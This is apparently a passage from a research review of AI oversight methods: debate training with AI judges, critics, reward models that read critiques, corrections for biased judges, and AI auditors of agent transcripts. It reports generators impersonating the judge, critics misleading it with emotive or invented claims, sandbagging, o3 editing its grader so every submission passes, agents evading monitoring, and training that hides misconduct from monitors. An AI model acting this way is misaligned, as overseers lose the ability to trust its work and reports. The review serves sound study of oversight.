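| Judge advised by a critic | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the known answers, a modest gain of two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues consider what happened after accuracy peaked more important. With the judge alone, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, whereas with the critic, accuracy levelled off near its peak. This matters most to developers who have no answer key for deciding when to stop training.

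The researchers tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. A judge that accepts nearly everything gets a low coefficient, even if most of its verdicts are right. For example, a judge that accepts 75 of 75 correct answers and 20 of 25 wrong ones is right 80% of the time, but its coefficient is only 0.40. The lone judge's coefficient fell steadily during training, while the advised judge's remained stable for much longer.

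The lone judge got worse because the generator had learned to write text that impersonated the judge or a critic. Such text appeared in about 90% of the generator's solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The generator did not learn to do this when it faced a critic, although it still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

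Some of the difference may come from slower learning. For stability, Kenton and colleagues used a learning rate a quarter as large in the debate runs, and only half of each batch trained the generator's solutions. The three runs with the lone judge differed only in their random seed, so they don't show what would have happened under equally slow training. But the generator in the debate runs wasn't simply too early in its training to have learned to cheat. It reached a higher peak, and its win rate against fixed versions of the critic suggests that it had mostly stopped improving about 40% of the way through.

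Another comparison suggests why policies learn to fool judges so readily. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, a policy rewarded for correct answers did much better on those problems than on new ones. For a policy rewarded by the judge, the gap in reward between training problems and new ones was much smaller. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge makes similar errors on every problem, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. A policy could therefore learn a trick from a few prompts and use it everywhere.

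### The critic games the judge too

In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. The generator's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think this is the default outcome of debate training with current models unless developers restrict the players.

The limit did not make the critic honest. It found real gaps in the generator's reasoning, but it also quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. It used bold type and capital letters, and told the judge that a solution contained a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. In most runs its instructions were to confirm correct solutions, which it did often early in training but rarely by the end, because it got no reward for persuading the judge to accept a correct solution.

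The blog version of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* accepts some dishonesty from the critic, and compares the ideal critic to a defence lawyer who makes the strongest case whatever the facts. After training, developers keep only the generator's first answer, so a dishonest critic matters only if it makes that answer worse.

A dishonest critic could still be useful, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the judge alone accepts 90% of correct answers and 70% of wrong ones. A critic that attacks everything might lower these rates to 60% and 20%. The judge now rejects many more correct answers, but the gap between the two rates has doubled from 20 percentage points to 40, and the generator learns to solve problems from that gap. If the critic becomes so persuasive that the judge accepts only 5% of both, the gap disappears and the generator learns nothing useful.

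The word limit keeps the critic from becoming that persuasive, but it can also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and say that finding a less restrictive way to balance the game is important future work.

Debate also relies on both players trying to win. The researchers tested a mild form of disobedience by instructing the generator to give wrong answers. At first it complied, and once wrote that it was supposed to give a wrong answer, but training overrode the instruction and peak accuracy was about the same as usual. A model with a lasting hidden goal may be harder to correct than one following a prompt. If both players were already misaligned, they could cooperate to fool the judge. Brown, Kirch and colleagues (2026) studied a related danger by trying to create models that deliberately underperform on certain topics throughout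 debate training, so that training can't improve them on those topics.

### A weaker judge and some failed alternatives

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words, so it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. The generator fooled this judge faster. Adding a critic helped, and letting the generator reply to the critique helped more. With that extra round, the weakened judge produced almost the same accuracy as the normal judge with a critique alone. The extra round didn't help the normal judge, probably because its verdicts were already reliable.

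The debates got worse. Against the weakened judge, the critic regularly invented quotations from the solution or claimed that the generator had misread the problem. The generator replied in capital letters and made accusations of its own. Even so, the judge made better decisions after hearing the reply, perhaps because it exposed some of the critic's inventions. The researchers consider this only tentative evidence for longer debates, because neither player behaved as they had hoped.

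Several other changes to the training did not reduce reward hacking:

- **Comparing two solutions.** The judge chose the better of two solutions, without a critic. The generator hacked this reward faster than the ordinary one.
- **Numbered steps.** The generator had to present its solution in short steps. Accuracy peaked at a lower level and then fell quickly.
- **Critics that didn't train.** Debates with a frozen critic did about the same as the judge alone, or worse. So did debates in which the judge could declare a draw.

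The failure of comparisons is surprising, because Rosu and Wang found that comparing investigations made their auditor's reward harder to hack. Comparisons may have failed because they always produce a winner. If both solutions to a hard problem are wrong, the more convincing one still earns the full reward, whereas a judge that examines them separately can reject both.

### Why did critics mislead the judge in a similar experiment?

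Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained a generator and a critic on mathematics with an AI judge. The generator became more accurate, but the judge became less reliable. The critic learned to condemn correct solutions in harsh, emotive language, and the judge increasingly accepted its criticisms. When the critic had two turns, it learned to agree with the solution in the first and attack it only in the second, when the generator could no longer reply.

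Kenton and colleagues attribute the different result mainly to the task. The other team used an easier dataset, where its policy could already solve most problems and its judge could already assess most solutions. Kenton and colleagues think this is why the other team limited the policy's reasoning to 768 tokens. On harder problems, a policy can still earn more reward by getting better at mathematics or criticism, so it has less need for persuasion.

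The word limit is another plausible explanation, since Kenton and colleagues' own critic dominated the judge when they ran it without a word limit. Judge strength probably matters too, since Wells and colleagues saw the same decline with a stronger judge, but slower and less severe. No experiment has varied the task, the limit and the judge separately, so their relative importance is unknown.

The two experiments agree more than their headline results suggest. In both, the critic tried to mislead the judge, but the generator still improved. This fits the earlier example, in which a judge that wrongly rejects many correct answers can still favour them over wrong ones. But on tasks without an answer key, developers can't tell whether a critic is merely harsh or has made the reward meaningless.

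A newer, more elaborate form of debate, called prover-estimator debate, did worse. In ordinary debate, a dishonest player can break an argument into parts and hide the flaw in one that is extremely hard to check. Prover-estimator debate counters this by having one player break down the claim while the other states how likely each part is to be true. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two small Llama models to play these roles on questions about long passages. The models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator or conveyed no useful information.

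Guan and Hou argue that the cause is a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what reinforcement learning can teach, rather than only model size. Their evidence is limited. The models had 1 billion parameters, and the researchers updated the prover only once every five iterations, for at most 100 iterations, or about 20 updates. The result shows that a proof about perfect players doesn't guarantee success with real ones, but it is weak evidence about what more capable models would learn.

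### When does a critic improve the judge's verdicts?

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal studied the judge's verdicts without training a policy in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A strong model attempted 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, and a second copy of the model agreed or disagreed with each solution and argued for its position. A weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the judge also decided after seeing only the first model's defense of its solution.

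The researchers scored the judge using macro-F1, which averages its score for identifying correct solutions and its score for identifying wrong ones, so a judge can't score well by accepting everything. The table shows how much the critic raised macro-F1 in each pairing, and how often the judge worked through the problem itself in a sample of its correct verdicts.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Gain from the critic | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
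|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5 122B and 35B | Code | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss 120B and 20B | Code | 1.4 points (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5 35B and Qwen3 4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues consider the more dependable figure. In the three successful pairings, the rate at which the judge accepted wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and it rejected correct ones about as often as before. Accepting fewer wrong solutions is more valuable for training than rejecting fewer correct ones, because rewarding a wrong solution teaches the policy to produce more like it.

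Elasky and colleagues explain the split with two conditions for success. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must treat the critic's statements as claims to check. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge. The judge also did much less checking once it had a critic and tended to summarise the critic's view as if it were a witness's testimony, which resembles over-reliance in people.

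Whether a critic helped depended on its advantage over the particular judge it was advising. All five strong models were better at checking solutions than at writing them, but criticism from two of them didn't help.

Five pairings are too few to establish this as a rule. Both conditions held in three pairings and failed in the other two, so the data can't show which one matters, or whether both reflect more capable models. A later version of the work, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), added mathematics problems and described the condition differently, finding that debate helps when the judge is above a certain level of capability.

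In the successful pairings, the advised judge scored within three points of the critic's own verdicts. A developer labelling a fixed set of answers could therefore have used the critic's verdicts directly and lost little accuracy. A separate judge is easier to justify in training, where an independent check limits what a critic can gain by making false claims. Elasky and colleagues didn't train a policy, so they couldn't measure that benefit.

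They also found that further rounds of argument added almost nothing. In the successful pairings, the verdict after a single critique matched the verdict after a full debate 94 to 99% of the time. Kenton and colleagues similarly found that an extra round helped their weakened judge but not their normal one.

### Does the critic have to learn alongside the policy?

A frozen critic would be simpler and cheaper than one that trains with the policy. Gould, Martin and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment (2026) found that it might be enough. They imitated training by generating many answers and selecting among them. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model scored every pair. At full strength, this selection would choose

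best solution = the one whose lowest score, over all its critiques, is highest

The researchers could vary the optimisation of the generator and the critic separately by selecting more or less strictly. When they selected solutions to ten programming questions using the judge's scores alone, the judge approved more of the chosen solutions but fewer were correct. Adding a critic reversed the loss in accuracy. Selecting the strongest critiques instead of typical ones made no clear difference. A follow-up analysis suggested that the critic helped mainly because averaging over many critiques gives a steadier score.

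The full study covered only 28 questions in three areas, and each question cost about $500 in model calls, including all the rebuttals. Letting the generator reply to the critique helped on programming and visual puzzles but hurt on formal proofs. The researchers say small benefits from optimising the critic wouldn't show up in these results.

This seems to contradict Kenton and colleagues, whose frozen critics did no better than no critic. The results probably differ because selecting among existing answers can't change the policy, whereas during real training a policy can learn over many steps which errors a fixed critic tends to miss.

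In *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a critic reads a generator's answer and names one specific thing that may be wrong with it, such as a false statement in a biography or an input that would break a program. An external checker then tests that claim. If the critic is right, it earns the reward. Otherwise, the generator does.

Checking a single claim can stand in for checking all of them because of a simple equivalence. If R(y, c) is 1 when answer y meets criterion c and 0 when it doesn't, then

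y meets every criterion when the minimum of R(y, c) over all c is 1

A perfect critic would always find the criterion with the lowest value, so checking that one would be enough. A real critic misses some errors, but training makes it better at finding them.

The table shows results for eight-sentence biographies written by a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters. The score is the share of statements that are correct according to Wikipedia.

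| Training method | Factual score | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.653 | – |
| Fixed reward model | 0.723 | – |
| Checking every statement | 0.867 | about 439,000 |
| Checking the critic's choice | 0.889 | about 77,000 |

The critic reduced the number of checks by a factor of 5.7 and slightly improved the result. Wu and colleagues also raised average scores on programming tests, beating the next best method by less than a point.

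With the critic frozen in the programming experiment, the share of its proposed tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds. With continued training, the share stayed above 39%. In the biographies, a smaller model facing a frozen critic reached a slightly higher factual score than one facing a trained critic, 0.825 against 0.817. But it did so partly by writing less, including about 18 correct facts per biography, compared with 22 for the model facing the trained critic and 20 before training.

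The external checker makes this method much safer than debate, because the critic gains nothing by sounding persuasive. But the checker has to be reliable. When Wu and colleagues replaced its results with random ones, the factual score fell below that of the untrained model. They recommend the method for other open-ended tasks such as stories, but a developer would first need a reliable way to confirm a critic's complaint about a story.

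### Do the results carry over to people?

A person could replace the AI judge in any of these designs, at least for a sample of answers. People and AI judges share some weaknesses, but the evidence is mixed on how far results with one apply to the other.

Kirchner and colleagues found that training a prover against a small AI verifier also affected how well humans could judge its solutions. They gave contractors 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct. When the researchers trained the prover only to get answers right, its solutions became harder for contractors to judge. When they used the prover-verifier game, contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately from round to round, but that prover solved fewer problems than one trained on correctness alone.

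Contractors also became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky prover's solutions, though this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. If it holds, errors that are hard for a small verifier to spot are also hard for hurried people to spot. However, the tasks were short mathematics problems, and no one argued with the contractors.

Results for debate transfer less well between human and AI judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compares the two and finds the difference described in its title. Experiments with weak AI judges may therefore underestimate how much debate would help people. But debate doesn't always help people either. Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers did no better after reading arguments for both sides than they did without help. In earlier research, debate helped people more than a single adviser did when the debaters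 could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. Short debates without full access to the text did not improve accuracy.

Kenton and colleagues also note that their judge and policy came from the same family of models and had similar training, so the judge's mistakes may not resemble those a person would make about a far more capable AI. But they add that developers may well use one generation of models to judge the next, which would make their experiment quite realistic.

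In that case, people would have a different job, which the blog version of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes as designing the rules of debate, auditing the results and revising the rules. With the word limit, for example, the researchers saw what the critic was doing, changed the rules and trained again.

### What about tasks without checkable answers?

All the successful training experiments used tasks where researchers could check the answers. This let them measure reward hacking, but it may also have made the judge's job easier. In mathematics, a good critique can point to one step, and the judge can redo the calculation. The judge has no similar way to check a criticism that an essay is dull. Kenton and colleagues warn that judges may find it much harder to separate sound arguments from persuasive ones on such tasks.

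Mathematics may have been harder for the judge partly because Kenton and colleagues asked it to decide whether the final answer was right, not whether the reasoning was sound. Even if the critic exposed a mistake in the reasoning, the answer could still be correct, and the judge might have had to solve the problem itself to find out. On a task where sound reasoning is the goal, pointing out the flaw might be enough.

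Elasky and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that critics could help by breaking a vague judgement into smaller claims. For example, a judge who can't say whether a research plan is good may still be able to check whether it ignores an obvious alternative cause. This approach would help least where the disagreement is about taste or values. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) argues that people still need to verify outputs when a task is inherently subjective.

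Kenton and colleagues propose to study open-ended tasks by training with a small judge and measuring quality with a more powerful one. Liu and colleagues' experiment shows the risk in that plan, because their policy learned to give answers that fooled both the judge it trained against and the stronger judge meant to catch them. A critic might prevent this by pointing out the trick to the first judge. Researchers would still need people to read a sample of the answers to find out whether the critic had worked.

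## How else can human judgement and AI critics be combined?

If people can read only a sample of a policy's answers, developers can use the human judgements to teach a reward model how much weight to give a critic's comments, to replace the AI labels most likely to be wrong, or to correct an AI judge's average error. Developers can also keep a critic out of training and give its findings only to the people who decide what to do with the trained model.

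### Reward models that read critiques

In the usual advisory arrangement, the rater gets the critique but the reward model doesn't. Developers can also give the critique to the reward model, which then computes r(x, y, k) instead of r(x, y), where k is the critique. The model is still trained to match human choices, so it can learn, for instance, that people care about false citations but not about quibbles over wording.

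Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, using 5,000 conversations in which a person had picked the better of two answers. A language model wrote a short critique of each answer, and the researchers trained a reward model on the answers and critiques together. They repeated this starting from three different language models. The table shows how often the resulting reward models scored the better answer higher on the reasoning questions in RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models.

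| Source of critiques | Llama 2 7B base | Command 35B base | Command R 35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 71.8% | 90.3% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 43.1% | 73.9% | 74.5% |
| Command R+ | 69.9% | 81.4% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 75.0% | 85.3% | 87.1% |

Good critiques helped the two base models a lot, but all these critiques made Command R worse. Ye and colleagues suggest that Command R had less to gain because it had already learned from a large amount of preference data.

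Critiques could greatly reduce the number of human labels needed. With GPT-4 Turbo's critiques, a reward model trained on 5,000 pairs scored better overall than one trained on 200,000 pairs without critiques, so the researchers estimate that one pair with good critiques is worth about 40 ordinary pairs. With Command R+'s critiques, the figure was about 18, and their advantage largely disappeared when the reward models with and without critiques were each trained on 200,000 pairs.

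This method works best with a strong critic, which is a problem for a developer whose own model is already the strongest available. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, had the reward model write its own critiques. Their method, Critic-RM, has four steps:

1. A language model writes several critiques of each answer in a labelled pair, and gives a score from 1 to 10 with each critique.
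2. The researchers keep the pair only if the average scores favour the answer that the label prefers.
3. The model summarises the critiques, or ranks them and keeps the best.
4. The researchers train the same model to write critiques like these, then gradually shift the training towards predicting the preferred answer from the answers and critiques.

The finished model writes a critique of each new answer before scoring it. It was 3.7 to 7.3% more accurate than standard reward models and AI judges. Its critiques also helped correct faulty reasoning, raising accuracy by 2.5 to 3.2%.

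The second step removes every pair on which the critic disagrees with the label. Many of these disagreements will be the critic's mistakes, but in others the critic may have detected a flaw that a human labeller missed. The reward model is therefore never trained on the cases where a critic is most useful.

A reward model's accuracy on a benchmark also doesn't guarantee a better policy. Ye and colleagues didn't train a policy with their reward models, and cited earlier work suggesting that better reward models lead to better policies. Liu and colleagues' later experiments cast doubt on this, because policies gamed some judges that agreed closely with trusted scores. The policies even gamed judges that, much like Critic-RM, reasoned in writing before giving a score.

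A reward model that reads critiques may have a similar weakness. During reinforcement learning, the critic comments on every new answer, so the policy can raise its reward by writing answers that attract favourable critiques, as it can in the direct arrangement. This can happen even if people supplied all the original labels, because those labels teach the reward model how much weight to give the critic on old answers, but not on answers that exploit the critic's blind spots. Adding critiques may not be enough to prevent gaming. Kenton and colleagues' frozen critics gave an AI judge little or no protection against it, although that judge had not learned from human choices, so the comparison is indirect.

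### Learning which labels should come from people

Developers can also divide the labelling between people and AI. They can learn from past data which kinds of item benefit from a human label, rather than routing by the AI's confidence, which fails when the AI is confidently wrong. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2024) collected human and AI labels for about 10,000 pairs of answers and trained reward models on many mixtures of the two. They then fitted another model to predict how well a reward model would perform from the features of the pairs that had human labels in its mixture. For a new set of pairs, developers can search for the mixture with the best predicted performance and pay people to label only the pairs that mixture assigns to them.

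The chosen mixtures produced better reward models than human or AI labels alone. Human labels helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns. This may be because an AI makes few mistakes on simple prompts, while people also struggle with the most complex ones.

In Xu and colleagues' study, people noticed social manipulation better than the AI did. A learned router could, for example, send possible cases of it to a person even when the AI was confident. But it can learn this only if its training data contains such cases with reliable labels. It also selects whatever mixture of human and AI judgements improves the score on a particular benchmark, and that improvement may not carry over to training.

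### Correcting a biased judge with a few true labels

Another method keeps all the AI's labels and corrects their average. Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a policy's answers are right. An AI judge scores a very large number of answers, and people label a small random sample, which the judge scores too. The estimate is

share right = people's pass rate on the sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on the other answers − judge's pass rate on the sample)

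The weight λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the true labels. If people pass 81% of a sample, and the judge passes 78% of that sample but only 76% of the other answers, the sample was probably a little easier than average. So with λ at 0.4, the estimate falls from 81% to 80.2%. A judge that is too harsh doesn't skew the estimate, because its harshness lowers both of its pass rates and cancels out.

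Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that an AI judge's verdicts can at best halve the number of true labels needed for a given precision if the judge agrees with those labels no more often than the policy is right. Neither collecting more AI verdicts nor using a different unbiased estimator on the same kind of data can overcome this limit.

The proof uses the correlation, ρ, between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. With unlimited AI verdicts, the true labels become more valuable by a factor of

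1 / (1 − ρ²), where ρ² = b / (1 − b) × (p − a)² / (a × (1 − a))

b is the share of answers that are right, p is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and a is the share of all answers that the judge accepts.

Suppose the policy is right on 80% of questions. The judge accepts 85% of its right answers and rejects 60% of its wrong ones, so the judge is correct 80% of the time as well. It accepts 76% of all answers. The formula gives

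ρ² = 4 × 0.09² / (0.76 × 0.24) = 0.178

and the factor is 1 / 0.822, or about 1.22. If people label 500 answers, adding unlimited verdicts from this judge is worth about 108 more human labels. At $1 per label, the developer saves $108, which would buy only 10,800 AI verdicts at one cent each.

In this example, the best weight λ is about 0.4. Setting λ to 1, which relies fully on the judge, would make the estimate less precise than one from the 500 human labels alone. The correction would still remove the judge's bias on average, but the judge's scattered errors would add more uncertainty than its verdicts removed.

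The factor comes close to two only when the policy is nearly always right and the judge rejects all its mistakes. If the policy and this judge are each wrong 5% of the time, all the judge's errors are rejections of right answers. The judge then rejects 10% of all answers, half of them wrongly, and the factor is about 1.9. Someone still has to find out which rejections are correct, so even in this favourable case the judge can't replace most of the human labels.

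In tests on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, and MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers, Dorner and colleagues found that the possible savings were often well below a factor of two. The savings exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes-or-no verdict increased the savings somewhat, and raised the factor slightly above two for one other model weaker than the judge.

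The limit holds only if the judge is no better at judging than the policy is at the task. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the policy, the maximum saving rises from a factor of two to a factor of four. Larger savings are possible where checking is much easier than answering, or where developers can train a specialised judge. Recursive reward modelling also assumes that checking is easier than answering.

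Skipping the correction because the judge seems accurate is risky. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge can reverse the order of models on yes-or-no questions if every model is right wherever the judge is right. The models then differ only on questions the judge gets wrong, where it marks correct answers as mistakes, so the best model scores lowest. Leading models often differ by only a few percentage points, so without further assumptions a judge would need to agree with the true labels more than 99% of the time to guarantee the right order.

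They also warn about judges that abstain when they are unsure. If developers leave out the answers a judge abstains on, and it abstains more often on one model's mistakes than on another's, the remaining scores are no longer a fair comparison of the models. Sending those answers to people avoids this problem because every answer then gets a verdict.

All these results are about measuring a policy, not training one. AI labels can still produce a good reward, as Lee and colleagues found, because better answers only need to score higher often enough for training to work. The limit matters when developers need to know whether training is working, especially if they use an AI as the gold judge.

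### A correction can go out of date

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's rates of accepting right and wrong answers into the estimate. In a simple version of this idea, a developer who knows both rates can work backwards from the judge's overall pass rate:

share right = (a − f) / (p − f)

where f is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. In the earlier example, f is 40%, and the calculation gives (0.76 − 0.40) / (0.85 − 0.40) = 80%, the correct result.

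However, training can change f. Suppose the policy learns to write more convincing wrong answers, so the judge now accepts 70% of its wrong answers, while the policy is still right only 80% of the time. The judge's pass rate rises to 82%. A developer who keeps using the old value of f would calculate that the policy is right 93% of the time. Zhou's experiments showed that this can easily happen.

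People therefore have to keep labelling new answers during training. A correction based on answers from before training fails when developers need it most, because by then the policy has learned to produce answers that the judge misjudges.

### Keeping a critic out of training

A developer can reduce this problem by keeping one critic out of training, so that its judgements don't count towards the policy's reward. The critic examines the finished policy, or versions saved during training. People read its findings and can then investigate further, stop training or refuse to release the model.

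A critic's approval is better evidence that an answer is good when the policy hasn't been trained against that critic. Suppose half of a policy's answers are good, and a critic accepts 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. An answer that the critic accepts has a 75% chance of being good. Now suppose the policy trains against the critic until the critic accepts 85% of the bad answers. If half of the answers are still good and the critic still accepts 90% of those, the chance falls to 51%, so the critic's approval provides almost no information about whether an answer is good.

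A critic kept out of training can still be fooled. Zhou's policy also got better at fooling judges that hadn't been used to reward it, though it fooled some much more than others. A separate critic helps more when its weaknesses differ from those of the judge used in training.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) makes the same point about AI safety methods in general. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If they all fail in the same circumstances, the chance is 10%, the same as with one safeguard. Dung and Mai conclude that a less reliable method can deserve priority if it fails in different circumstances from the others. By this reasoning, developers may gain more from a critic that examines different evidence, for example by running the code or reading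 the model's activations, than from a slightly better model that reads the same answers.

### Does the pressure leak back through the developers?

Developers can end up training a policy against a critic by hand, even if they keep its scores out of the reward. If the critic finds a problem, they will probably revise the training data and try again, and they may repeat this until the critic finds nothing.

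How much harm this does depends on how the developers respond. Suppose 100 training runs produce 20 models with a hidden flaw, and a critic detects the flaw in 18 of them with no false alarms. If the developers discard those 18, two of the remaining 82 models are flawed, or about 2%. If they instead revise the 18 until the critic finds nothing, and the revisions remove the flaw from nine but only hide it in the other nine, the critic approves all 100 models, and 11 of them are flawed.

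This pressure is usually much weaker than the pressure from reinforcement learning. Picking one of ten finished models according to a critic's verdict gives the policy very little information about what the critic accepts, while a direct reward gives feedback on every answer. But developers often also read the critic's explanation and write new training examples to address its complaint, and those examples can teach the policy a great deal about what the critic looks for.

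Training against a monitor can hide misconduct instead of removing it. An economic model by Joshua Gans and Richard Holden similarly predicts that more frequent audits deter some violations but encourage better concealment of the rest (described in Nordqvist, 2026, *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase*).

A critic is useful only if its findings sometimes change developers' decisions. When it finds a problem, developers can look for the cause and change the training more broadly, without writing examples that resemble the critic's tests. Kutasov and colleagues did something similar when they trained Claude on ethical advice instead of scenarios like the ones in their main test. Developers can also keep a second critic that they consult only before release, and record how many versions they tried before one passed. The second critic becomes less useful each time its verdict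 leads to another revision.

### How well do AI auditors work?

AI auditors are critics that read records of an AI agent's actions and flag possible misconduct. People need this help because the records can be enormous. In 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated a hack by a swarm of AI agents involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long, and about 1.2 million fragments of files. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyse the evidence.

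METR's investigators warned that their AI assistants were often unreliable. One model, GPT-5.6 Sol, often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. This resembles over-reliance in people, except that here an AI auditor deferred to the agent it was investigating. The investigators also said that their own impressions probably reflected their assistants' biases, and that their methods would not have worked if the assistants had been deliberately deceptive.

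Hall and Thompson tested auditors on transcripts from an earlier METR dataset, which contains 10,919 records of agents working on software and research tasks (METR, 2025). Reviewers checked 2,690 of the records by hand and confirmed 1,014 as harmless. The misconduct in the dataset includes reward hacking and sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). In one reward-hacking case, instead of solving a programming problem, OpenAI's o3 edited the function that graded its work so that every submission would pass.

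METR's best auditors had caught about 80 to 90% of the misconduct while wrongly flagging 5% of the harmless transcripts. Hall and Thompson repeated the tests with two of METR's original auditors and three newer models. At the same false-alarm rate, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. OpenTools' news summary, *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, gives the rates as 98% for reward hacking and 71 to 81% for sandbagging. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused the task when given Hall and Thompson's prompt.

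The sandbagging figures may be too optimistic. METR found no natural cases of deliberate sandbagging in its records, so it instructed models to sabotage their tasks and then removed mentions of the instructions from their written reasoning. It cautions that many of the resulting examples are obvious. METR's auditors also needed to see the agents' reasoning to detect sandbagging well, because poor work often leaves no sign that it was deliberate. The reasoning made little difference for detecting reward hacking, since the cheating appears in the code.

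### The load on human reviewers

Even a 5% false-alarm rate can be too high, because misconduct is usually rare. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of evading monitoring in around 2% of them. Severe cases of misrepresenting success were about as common.

Suppose an AI auditor reads 10,000 sessions, 2% of which contain serious misconduct. If it catches 80% of the bad sessions and wrongly flags 5% of the others, reviewers get 160 real cases and 490 false alarms, so only about one alert in four is real. At 15 minutes per session, checking the alerts takes about 160 hours, compared with 2,500 hours to read every session. However, the auditor misses 40 serious cases that nobody will read.

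OpenTools gives a somewhat better ratio from Hall and Thompson's work, about 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, so about two in five alerts are real. The ratio depends heavily on how common the misconduct is and how much of it the auditor tries to catch, and Hall and Thompson found that trying harder to catch every case produced more false alarms. They conclude that the auditors they tested aren't a practical way to catch nearly all misconduct but are extremely useful for estimating how common it is.

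That second use also needs care when misconduct is rare. In the example, the auditor flags 6.5% of sessions. Correcting for its errors gives (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 2%, which is the true rate of misconduct. But if the true false-alarm rate is 6% instead of 5%, the same alerts imply that misconduct occurs in only 0.7% of sessions. Even a test on all 1,014 transcripts that METR's reviewers confirmed as harmless would leave the false-alarm rate uncertain by more than a percentage point in either direction. The rate could also differ for other agents and tasks. Reviewers therefore have to check a random sample of alerts, and some sessions that the auditor didn't flag, before they can rely on the estimate.

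AI checkers are improving quickly at a related task, finding errors in policy research papers. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) reports that the best models found about 30% of the errors in early 2025, and one found 99% in July 2026. The lowest price for finding half of the errors fell roughly 90-fold in a year. If auditors of agents improve as much, people could get far fewer false alarms without missing more cases. But unlike the errors in a paper, an agent may learn to avoid detection if developers train it on the auditor's verdicts.

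### The designs compared

The prices in the table below come mainly from Lambert's textbook. AI labels used to cost more. *JudgeLM* (2023) spent about $4,000 on 100,000 judgements from GPT-4, or four cents each. The routing figure assumes that an AI labels every item for one cent and people label 15% of them for $1 each. The highest figure for a critic outside training is METR's bill divided by the number of transcripts, although the bill also covered analysing other files.

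| Design | Who decides | What the policy is optimised against | Main failure | Cost per judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | A person | A reward model fitted to human labels | People miss flaws or reward answers that only look good | About $1 to more than $10 |
| Critic advises a person | A person who has read the critique | A reward model fitted to the assisted labels | The person defers to the critic, or the reward model can't detect what the critic found | The human price, plus a critique and extra reading time |
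| Lie detector alerts a labeller | A person, who takes more care over flagged answers | A reward model fitted to those labels | The policy learns to tell lies that the detector misses | The human price, higher for flagged answers |
| AI labels, including constitutional AI | An AI judge | A reward model fitted to AI labels | Consistent errors survive averaging | Less than 1 cent |
| Direct AI scores, including rubrics | An AI judge | The judge's own score | The policy exploits the judge's blind spots | Often less than 1 cent, but for every answer in training |
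| Critic argues before an AI judge | An AI judge that has read the critique | The judge's verdicts | The critic misleads the judge | Several AI calls |
| Prover-verifier game | A small AI verifier, with known answers | Correctness and the verifier's score | The prover learns to predict the verifier's mistakes | An AI call, plus the cost of a known answer |
| Critic names one fault for checking | An external checker | The result of the check | The checker is unreliable, or the critic misses the fault | An AI call and one check |
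| Reward model reads critiques | People label the original pairs | A reward model that reads each answer with its critique | The policy writes answers that attract favourable critiques | The human price for each original pair, then an AI critique for each new answer |
| Routing between people and AI | A person for selected items, an AI for the rest | A reward model fitted to the mixed labels | The AI's confident errors never reach a person | About 16 cents |
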